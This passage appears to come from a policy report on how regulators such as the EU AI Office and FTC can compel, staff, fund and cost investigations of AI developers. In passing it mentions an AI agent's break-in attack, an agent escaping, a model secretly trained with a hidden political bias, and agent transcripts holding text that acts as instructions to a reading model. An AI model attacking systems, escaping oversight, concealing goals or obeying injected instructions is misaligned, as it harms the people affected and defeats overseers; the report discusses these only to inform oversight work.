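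A forced test also resembles a blood or handwriting sample more than testimony. American courts allow police to compel these samples because they don't reveal what the suspect thinks, and a model's answers don't reveal what its developer thinks either. Even if an agent writes "my developers knew this was illegal", investigators still need a document or a witness to show that the developers knew.

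EU law gives companies a limited right not to admit an infringement. In *Orkem* (1989), the Court of Justice held that a company must supply facts and documents, even if they help to prove a case against it, but need not answer questions that would force it to admit an infringement. Under this rule, a company would have to comply with an order to ask its model 500 questions and send the regulator the answers, because the order requests facts. It could refuse to explain why it ran a test that it knew was illegal, because answering would mean admitting an infringement. It could probably also refuse an order to design a test that proves its safeguards were inadequate.

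American companies could also object that an order forces them to speak, which the First Amendment restricts. Lu thinks the government can probably require objective measurements, but that subjective assessments are harder to demand lawfully. Lu argues that making a company write decryption software is compelled speech. By that reasoning, an order to hand over an existing version of a model that doesn't refuse requests would be less open to this objection than an order to build one.

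Apple made a similar objection in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to write software to unlock an attacker's iPhone. The FBI found another way into the phone before the court ruled. An AI regulator can avoid this dispute by obtaining the weights and having its own experts fine-tune the model.

| What the regulator orders | Closest existing rule | What no court appears to have decided |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over the weights | Companies must produce relevant records, even incriminating ones | Whether the First Amendment protects weights as speech |
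| Run the model on chosen questions | US companies can't claim the right against self-incrimination; EU companies must supply facts | Whether new answers from a model count as facts under *Orkem* |
| Build a version without safeguards | None that fits closely | Whether the order compels speech |
| Say whether the results show a violation | EU companies can refuse to admit an infringement | How *Orkem* applies to cases under the AI Act |

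### Trade secrets and access to the file

A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The weights of an unreleased model would normally qualify. Trade secret status restricts what a regulator can do with the weights, but it doesn't let the owner withhold them. A US federal employee who discloses a trade secret without authority commits a crime. Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to protect confidential material and delete data they no longer need, and the European Commission must hold its outside experts to the same rules.

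Developers have mostly gone to court over disclosure to the public. xAI challenged a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. It argued that the requirement was both an unconstitutional taking of its trade secrets and compelled speech (Sokhansanj, 2026, *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*).

In March 2026 a federal court found that xAI was unlikely to win its takings claim as pleaded. According to Chambers' legal guide *Trade Secrets 2026*, the court accepted that datasets could "hypothetically" be trade secrets but criticised xAI's "generalized, abstract" pleading. The case is now before an appeals court, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*. A developer would have a weaker takings claim against a regulator that keeps the material confidential, because the secret would keep its value.

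Confidentiality is harder to maintain once a case leads to a fine, because the accused company has a right to see the evidence. Suppose the AI Office accuses a developer of ignoring a risk, and its file includes a hospital's server logs and a rival's description of its own safeguards. Under Article 8 of Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, the developer receives every document that the preliminary findings mention, with secrets redacted. The developer also names a few outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, who can generally see the whole unredacted file, except the authorities' internal documents. They may not share what they see with the developer.

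These experts can't be the developer's employees when they get access. An expert who joins the developer or a competitor during the investigation, or in the three years after it, must report the terms of the job and confirm that they no longer have access to the documents. But the regulation doesn't forbid the move, and the expert keeps whatever they remember from the documents. People who understand leading models well enough to advise on such a case are quite likely to work for a developer next.

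In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document if the harm from disclosing it would outweigh the benefit to the defence. It can also restrict viewing of material to the Commission's premises, which would be sensible for anything as valuable as another company's weights.

Under Article 9, the Commission can make a company justify each claim of confidentiality and supply a redacted copy. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the document as not confidential. If the Commission rejects a claim, the company has a week to object. The Commission can then overrule the objection and disclose the material as little as a week later, which leaves the company hardly any time to ask a court to intervene.

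Anyone who volunteers documents agrees that the accused developer may get access to them under these rules. This includes the hospital in the example, because the AI Office can only request its logs. Officials should explain the rule to the hospital before it sends them.

### Whether trade agreements protect weights

Some trade agreements restrict demands for source code. Article 19.16 of the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement, which took effect in 2020, bars each member country from requiring access to source code owned by a company from another member country as a condition of selling or using the software. The ban also covers "an algorithm expressed in that source code". But a regulator or court may still order a company to preserve the code and make it available for a specific investigation, inspection or enforcement action, with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure.

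The ban probably doesn't cover weights. The agreement defines an algorithm as a defined sequence of steps, whereas weights are numbers that training produces, and they are not in the source code. A developer could argue that the code does nothing useful without the weights, so only the two together express the algorithm. No trade panel appears to have ruled on this.

Whether the ban covers weights would rarely matter in an investigation, because the exception would apply if it did. But it would matter if Canada required every American developer to deposit its weights before selling a model there. Requiring only a hash of each version would avoid the problem.

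Other agreements have different exceptions. The EU's agreement with the UK, for example, exempts demands under competition law and some demands that protect users' safety online, but it has no general exemption for investigations. A drafter therefore has to check each agreement.

### When an investigation punishes speech

A demand for information can hurt an organisation even if the agency never proves a violation. In 2023 Media Matters, a left-leaning non-profit that monitors the American media, reported that companies' advertisements were appearing beside pro-Nazi posts on X, and X sued. In May 2025 the FTC sent Media Matters a civil investigative demand as part of an inquiry into advertising boycotts. According to the federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit, 2025), the agency wanted budgets, communications and studies of online advertising, with "all data sets and code" needed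 to repeat the studies.

Media Matters sued in June. On 15 August Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the demand, finding that Media Matters would probably prove that the FTC had sent it in retaliation for the article. She also thought the demand was so broad that it undermined the FTC's stated reason for it (Washington Times, 2026). The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a conservative advocacy group, calls it "almost unheard of" for a court to stop an agency before the agency has tried to enforce a demand.

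The appeals court refused in October to suspend the ruling. MediaPost's *Court Preserves Block On FTC Probe Of Media Matters* reports that the judges split 2–1 and that the majority stressed the "unique and (thus far) undisputed facts".

The judges never decided the full appeal. A week after the hearing in April 2026, the FTC asked to drop it. MLex's *US FTC moves to voluntarily dismiss appeal in Media Matters suit* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that it no longer needed the information because it had settled with three advertising agencies. Media Matters accused the FTC of trying to avoid a defeat.

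The ACLU of D.C., a civil liberties group that supported Media Matters, reports that the court dismissed the appeal on 4 May (*Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*, 2026). Media Matters (2026) says the FTC agreed in a binding settlement never to send it the same or a substantially similar demand. Other companies can cite the two earlier rulings but have no final appeals decision to rely on.

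A Supreme Court decision from the same spring may help developers more. New Jersey investigators had subpoenaed donor information from First Choice, an anti-abortion pregnancy centre. The justices unanimously let First Choice sue before any court had enforced the subpoena, because the demand itself could deter donors (Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues, *First Choice Women’s Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport*, 2026). *Decision Analysis—First Choice Women’s Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026), by the law firm King & Spalding, calls the ruling a potentially powerful tool against civil investigative demands too. But the decision concerned when an organisation can sue, and a developer would still have to show that a demand burdened its speech or another federal right.

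AI companies are obvious targets for political pressure, because their chatbots answer questions about elections, wars and abortion for hundreds of millions of people. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that officials who can vet models might ask a company to "explain why your model disagrees with federal policy on X". An official could also order tests of a model on thousands of political questions, then demand every document about its answers. The company might change the model just to end the inquiry. FIRE and the ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), filed in support of Media Matters, argues that investigations can be used to intimidate speakers in this way.

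The James Madison Institute prefers voluntary testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department. Voluntary testing would remove the threat, but a company could refuse the test or set its terms. OpenAI, for example, limited METR's investigation to seven questions.

Lawmakers could instead keep the power compulsory and make it harder to abuse. They could require officials to name the suspected violation in every demand and explain why the evidence is relevant, and let the company challenge the demand before complying. They could also restrict how officials use the answers, as Article 75a of the AI Act does.

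Court review has weaknesses. Media Matters could point to public statements by officials that suggested a political motive, but a more careful official would leave less evidence. The case also took almost a year from the demand to the settlement, a delay that a large developer can withstand more easily than a small one.

A developer could secretly train a model to favour a foreign government, and investigators would have to ask the model political questions to find out. Banning all questions about a model's political answers would therefore go too far. A better rule would allow such questions only when officials can tell a judge which hidden behaviour they suspect and how the questions would reveal it.

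## Staff, expertise and cost

Even if a court upholds a regulator's demand for a model's weights, the regulator needs engineers who can run the model and lawyers who can use the results to build a case. Good lawyers are expensive. Engineers who understand leading models are scarcer, and AI companies pay them far more than governments do.

### Who works at the agencies

How well staffed the AI Office looks depends on which units are counted. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for it, told a member of the European Parliament in mid-2026 that it employed more than 140 people, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. But the office also promotes AI development in Europe, and two units do most of the enforcement. Those two units had 71 staff in total when the new powers took effect in August, according to Politis' *EU Begins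 Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

The AI Safety unit, one of the two, has most of the people who can test models. Virkkunen said it had more than 40 staff, mostly with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a lower figure of 36 for late July. If 36 is right, the other unit, which handles regulation and compliance, has about 35 people. In August the AI Office sent information requests to more than 30 companies, so the two units had roughly two people for each company, and investigating a break-in would add to their work.

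The AI Office may gain more staff. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* that in November 2025 the office was planning to hire another 53 people, partly to centralise enforcement. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertised about 40 enforcement posts for 2027, all dependent on a budget that the EU had not yet agreed. The contracts initially run for one year and can be extended to a total of six. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, so a case could easily outlast the first contract of the engineer who tested the model.

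If the Commission fills all 40 posts and nobody leaves, the two units will have 111 people. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has said they need at least 200. Christoph cites a report by Pour Demain, a think tank, that recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises New York Times reporting that limits on staff and money have hampered enforcement of the act.

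The FTC is about eight times the size of the whole AI Office, but it enforces 80 or more laws. It used 1,292 posts in 2024 and 1,225 in 2025. Congress gave it $383.6 million for 2026, enough for 1,100 posts according to National Law Review's *FTC Submits Budget Request for FY 2027* (2026). In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*, the FTC asks for $426.7 million and 1,183 posts, 583 of them for consumer protection. The law firm Steptoe reports that roughly one in five federal lawyers left between the end of 2024 and March 2026, and cites an estimate of around 60 departures at the FTC.

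Very few of the FTC's staff could test a model. When the agency set up its Office of Technology in 2023, it planned to hire about 12 technologists, roughly doubling the number it had, according to Popular Science's *The FTC is trying to get more tech-savvy*. That suggests a total of about 24 for the entire agency. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex (2026) that the funding increase he wants for 2027 would help pay for lawsuits and for economists, lawyers and paralegals.

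The agency can still win an AI case when the test is simple. It alleged that the company Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when independent testing put the figure at 53%. Anyone with an account and a set of texts could run that test, but replaying an agent's 30-hour attack on a copy of an unreleased model is much harder.

The UK AI Security Institute has far more technical staff than either. In August 2025 it employed around 250 people, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. But it cannot compel a developer to give it anything, and neither can the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, for which Congress allowed up to $10 million in 2026.

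| Agency | Can test models | Handles cases | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | 36 to just over 40 people in the safety unit (mid-2026) | About 35 in the other enforcement unit | €46.5 million (reported in 2025) |
| FTC | About 24 technologists (planned in 2023) | Most of about 1,100 posts (2026) | $383.6 million (2026) |
| UK AI Security Institute | About 90 technical staff (August 2025) | None, because it has no powers of compulsion | £100 million at its launch in 2023 |
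| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | A small team for voluntary tests | None, for the same reason | Up to $10 million (2026) |

Britain's AI testers work at the AI Security Institute, while the CMA and Ofcom hold the legal powers. This is easier to fix than a shortage of testers, because the institute could lend its engineers to the regulators for individual cases.

National authorities under the AI Act are starting with fewer resources. The Dutch data protection authority began its work on algorithms in 2023 with an extra €1 million a year, which the government planned to raise to €3.6 million by 2026. Spain created a separate agency for AI and planned for about 80 staff. The delay to the main duties for high-risk systems gives these authorities some time to prepare. New York has less time, because its new AI office, inside the state's financial regulator, was only starting to register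 developers in November 2026, weeks before the RAISE Act takes effect.

### Competing with AI companies for engineers

In September 2025 the AI Office was advertising salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, on which staff pay little tax. Transformer reports that technical workers at leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million a year. At $1 million, one such worker costs as much as 8 to 18 AI Office recruits. A few company pay packages reach hundreds of millions of dollars, which no government will match.

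Besides pay, another obstacle is that hiring takes months, and some candidates have accepted other jobs while they waited. Recruits must also be EU citizens, and the office is under informal pressure to balance nationalities. Applications to be its lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the post was still vacant in September 2025. Politis reports that the office has since appointed an Oxford professor, Alessandro Abate, as chief scientific adviser.

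The office has still recruited some good people, including a researcher from Oxford and an engineer from Google. It has also lost at least two to the UK institute, which pays more than the ordinary civil service and can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. The institute's chair says that freedom from much of the usual government bureaucracy has helped too. Nobody has measured which of these advantages mattered most, but a government could copy all three.

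A special pay scale for perhaps 20 or 30 engineers seems justified despite the strongest objection to it, which is that the regulator's lawyers, whose work is no easier, would resent it. An investigation can need many specialisms. The Commission's recruitment call lists experts in training large models, reading their internals, securing weights, attacking safeguards and running AI hardware, among others. A unit of 36 may have only one or two people for each of these, so a single resignation can leave it unable to do some kinds of test.

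Agencies can also share technical staff. A team of 20 testers could check a lender's model for the financial regulator in March and a shopping assistant for the competition authority in June. Neither agency would have to build its own secure room or keep a specialist it rarely needs. In July 2026, Executive Vice-President Virkkunen announced that the EU would invite bids to expand its capacity to evaluate AI, especially in cybersecurity, and hoped to have this running by 2027 (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*).

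A shared unit needs rules about which agency's case comes first, or the smallest agency will always wait. It also has to keep the evidence from each case separate. Article 75a restricts how officials use evidence, so a tester who notices signs of a cartel in a chatbot's logs could not simply tell colleagues in competition enforcement.

### Toyota's throttles and NASA's engineers

American car regulators ran into the same shortage in 2010. In August 2009, a Lexus, made by Toyota, had sped out of control near San Diego and killed the four people inside. Toyota recalled millions of cars because the accelerator pedal could stick or get trapped by a floor mat. Many drivers and safety campaigners suspected another cause, the electronic throttle, in which a sensor reads the pedal's position and a computer controls how much air reaches the engine. A software fault might open the throttle with nobody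 touching the pedal, and leave no trace for a mechanic to find.

NHTSA, the road safety regulator, had very few electrical or software engineers, a point members of Congress stressed at hearings in February 2010. The next month the Transportation Department asked for help from NASA, whose engineers had expertise in electronics that must not fail in space. It also asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, to study how NHTSA dealt with electronic faults in general. It expected the two studies to cost about $3 million in total, including buying some cars.

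Over ten months, NASA engineers analysed more than 280,000 lines of Toyota's code, partly with software that searches for errors. They also tested the circuits for faults and bombarded cars with electromagnetic radiation to see whether interference could open the throttle. They found tin whiskers, hair-thin growths of metal that can cause a short circuit, in a pedal from a car whose driver had complained. A short circuit there could make the car jerk, but it did not explain the high-speed cases.

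In February 2011 NASA reported that it had found no electronic fault that could cause the dangerous, high-speed incidents. It added that the lack of proof "does not mean it could not occur". NHTSA concluded that floor mats and sticking pedals remained the only known causes.

In 2013 an Oklahoma jury heard a case about a 2007 crash that killed a passenger in a Toyota Camry. Michael Barr, a software expert for the victims, had studied the car's code with a team for far longer than NASA did. He testified that the code had faults which could cause unintended acceleration, and that NASA had wrongly believed part of the computer's memory was protected against errors. The jury found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million, and Toyota settled before the jury could add punitive damages.

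Toyota rejected Barr's conclusions, and one verdict does not show that software caused the other crashes. But if Barr was right about the memory, excellent engineers from an independent agency had relied on a wrong description of the product. AI investigators who don't test what the company tells them could make the same mistake about which filters were active or which version of the model was running.

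In a January 2012 report, the National Academies considered NHTSA justified in closing its investigation, but doubted that it was ready for cars that depended more and more on software. They recommended a standing panel of outside technical advisers rather than hiring an expert in every technology. They also recommended a review of the staff and testing facilities that defect investigators would need, and more involvement in the safety standards that the industry's engineers write. They wanted more cars to carry data recorders.

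Most of this advice suits an AI regulator, but borrowed engineers leave when the case ends, so the agency must also retain its own. NHTSA had roughly 770 employees at the start of 2025 and lost about a quarter of them within months. Finding independent experts is a harder problem for an AI regulator. NASA neither builds cars nor depends on companies that do, but hardly any organization outside the AI companies has comparable experience with leading models, and most of the people with that experience have worked with or for those companies.

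### Choosing outside experts

The Commission can find experts to evaluate a general-purpose model through an open call, a standing list of qualified candidates, ordinary public procurement, or direct appointment from the 60-member scientific panel. In cases about AI systems, Article 75a also lets the AI Office borrow investigators from national authorities that agree, or ask an authority to inspect on its behalf.

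Article 3 of Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 tells the European Commission what to consider when it judges whether an expert is independent:

- whether the expert and a developer share owners, management, staff or resources
- whether the expert has evaluated models for the Commission before
- whether the expert has had contracts with the developer under investigation, or any other developer, in at least the past 12 months

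The second item matters because an expert who relies on Commission contracts for income has a reason to find what the Commission hopes to find, however useful their experience is. The last item also covers the developer's rivals, who might want the developer to be fined.

Each expert must declare any interests and stay independent throughout. The developer can send the Commission reasoned objections. The Commission may dismiss an expert if circumstances change enough to cast serious doubt on their independence, or if the objections "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the criteria. A developer would rarely meet that standard, so it probably can't use objections to remove every expert it dislikes.

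None of the three items is an automatic bar, so METR could qualify even though it has staff inside Anthropic. An engineer who left a developer 13 months ago falls outside the minimum look-back period but may still own shares in that developer worth millions. The words "at least" let the Commission look back further, and the declaration of interests should reveal the shares.

Owning shares in a company is a worse conflict of interest than having once worked for it under contract, because the shares can still lose value if the expert writes a damaging report. A regulator could refuse experts who hold shares and accept those who disclose past work. For the most important findings, it could appoint two experts with ties to different companies and have one of its own staff repeat the main tests. This is expensive, but it costs much less than losing the case because one expert owned shares.

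Brundage and colleagues also recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditing, in either direction. Banning a regulator's former staff from joining a developer for two years would reassure the public, but many young engineers would refuse a government job on those terms, because the prospect of moving to industry later helps make the low pay tolerable. Paying them during part of the ban would help.

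### Audits that companies pay for

A legislature can also make companies pay for outside audits before anything goes wrong, as Illinois will for the largest developers from 2028. A regulator can learn less from an audit if the auditor had to take more on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much an auditor took on trust.

| Level | What the auditor can say | Status in January 2026 |
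|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly how a particular system performs, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best of current practice; recommended for all leading developers |
| AAL-2 | More about risks across the company, with more confidential information and less reliance on its statements | Recommended soon for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | More again, with fewer assumptions taken for granted | Not yet feasible |
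| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

Nobody can yet deliver the two audit levels that would be most useful against a dishonest company. A competent AAL-1 audit may still fail to detect that a company has hidden its worst test results. A regulator should therefore treat a clean audit as weak evidence of innocence. The working papers may be more useful to the regulator than the auditor's conclusion, because they record what the company told the auditor and when.

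Audits also go out of date quickly. An annual audit finished in January may be no help in assessing an agent that escapes in July. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and want findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold.

Several American states are turning to independent verification organisations, expert bodies that the state licenses or approves to assess AI. Kalkar and colleagues describe the laws so far. California passed one in September 2026 that lets its government designate such organisations, but no company has to use them. Connecticut is setting up a pilot with up to five organisations. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require large developers to undergo an assessment every six months.

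Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version, setting and use the organisation examined. That would stop a company using one good result to advertise a whole family of models. They also warn of conflicts of interest when the company chooses and pays its assessor. Brundage and colleagues want a body that would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. They model it on the one Congress created for company accounts after the Enron scandal.

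Mandatory audits could make the staff shortage worse at first. Auditors need the same engineers as regulators and can charge companies enough to pay higher salaries. Illinois may find in 2028 that the best testers have left public agencies to audit the developers those agencies investigate. In the long run, more people should train for this work as the market grows, but a regulator that outsources all its technical work in the meantime will struggle to tell a good audit from a bad one.

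In an open letter to EU leaders, European campaigners asked the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims about computing and test results. They noted that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

### Letting AI read the documents

AI can save the most money in an investigation on reading. At 50 documents an hour, people would take about 40,000 hours to read two million documents. The FTC expects to spend $282.2 million on pay and benefits for 1,183 posts, or about $239,000 each. That is $149 an hour for someone who works 1,600 hours a year, so the reading would cost about $6 million. If each document has 1,500 word fragments and using a model costs an assumed $5 per million fragments, the model could read everything once for $15,000.

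It is hard to know what the model missed. Suppose it marks most of the two million documents as irrelevant, and officials check 2,000 of those at random and find nothing relevant. By the rule of three, up to 0.15% of the rejected documents could still matter, which is around 3,000 documents. To lower that limit to 300, officials would have to check 20,000 and still find nothing, which would take 400 hours. That is far less than the 40,000 hours needed to review every document, but a single message can decide a case, and no sample of practical size can rule out that the model missed one. People who know the case therefore still need to run targeted searches.

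An agency must also choose carefully which model it uses to read evidence. Sending a developer's secrets to a rival's service would be indefensible, so the agency needs a model on its own machines or a contract with very strict terms. The developer's own model is a poor choice for reading evidence against the developer, a problem METR's investigators had to accept at OpenAI. An agent's transcript may also contain text that works as an instruction to whatever model reads it, whether or not anyone intended that.

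### The cost of one serious investigation

Investigating a case like the Hugging Face break-in requires officials to read internal messages, question staff and replay the attack on a copy of the model. The estimate below assumes that this takes ten people one year. It puts the cost of each person at about $361,000, which is the FTC's total budget request divided by its number of posts, and so includes rent, security and computers.

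| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| A lead investigator and three lawyers | $1.44 million |
| Two people to organise documents and logs | $0.72 million |
| Three model testers and a server and security engineer | $1.44 million |
| Two outside specialists for three months each, at an assumed $50,000 a month | $0.3 million |
| Sixteen processors for six months and 48 more for one month, at an assumed $5 an hour | $0.53 million |
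| AI tools to analyse transcripts, at what the work at OpenAI used | $0.4 million |
| Secure room, travel and recording testimony, assumed | $0.2 million |
| **Total** | **About $5 million** |

The extra 48 processors, used for a month of intensive replays, cost about $175,000, so doubling them would hardly change the total. A second year with the same team would add $3.6 million, and a court fight could easily last that long. Some of the FTC's average overhead may overlap with the later items, which would make the true figure slightly lower. As a rough check, the two Toyota studies were expected to cost $3 million in 2010, or more than $4 million today, not including NHTSA's own investigators.

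A regulator of this size could afford to match the companies' pay. Paying each of the four technical staff $1 million instead of $239,000 would raise the total to about $8 million, a small fraction of the maximum fine for a large developer, which can exceed €1 billion. The government pay scale is a much bigger obstacle than the money.

How many such cases an agency could run depends on what else it has to do:

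| Agency | Assumption | Investigations a year |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office now | A third of its 71 enforcement staff | Two |
| AI Office with 40 more staff | A third of 111 | Three |
| FTC | 5% of the $213.7 million it requests for consumer protection | Two |
| UK AI Security Institute | A third of its 90 technical staff | Technical work for seven, but only with a regulator's powers |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Its whole $10 million | Two, if it had the powers and did nothing else |
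| Dutch authority's algorithm work | Its whole €3.6 million | None |

The AI Office already has two potential cases, against OpenAI and Anthropic. If it opens formal proceedings in both, by this estimate it will have no staff left to investigate the next break-in. Two cases would take eight of the FTC's roughly 24 technologists, or a third. The FTC would have the money for more lawyers long before it could find more testers.

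These are rough numbers, and a narrower case would be much cheaper. Checking whether a shopping assistant favours its owner's store might take three people two months. That is another reason to start with the least access needed to answer the question.

### Charging the companies

Article 75a(1) of the AI Act lets the European Union's AI Office recover from a company all the supervision and enforcement costs related to a violation, including staff and technical resources. A company that broke the rules could therefore have to pay the $5 million as well as a fine.

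The provision would recover only part of the office's costs. It covers AI systems but not general-purpose models, so it would not pay for the cases that need the most expensive testing. The office has to spend the money first, and it can charge a company only when it finds a violation. If it ran two equally expensive investigations and found a violation in only one, it would recover at most half its costs. Relying on this income would also give the office a reason to find violations, so companies should pay into the general budget instead.

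A yearly levy avoids that problem, because developers pay it whether or not they have done anything wrong. Banks already pay for much of their own supervision this way, and New York's law lets the state charge large developers for its new AI office. If ten developers paid an average of $5 million a year, the levy would cover ten serious investigations, or more realistically three investigations and a permanent team of decently paid testers.

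Levies can make a regulator too lenient with the companies that fund it, especially if those companies can switch regulators. Before the financial crisis, some American lenders could choose their supervisor by changing their type of charter. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved to a more lenient supervisor this way in 2007. A developer that sells its models in the EU cannot choose its regulator like this.
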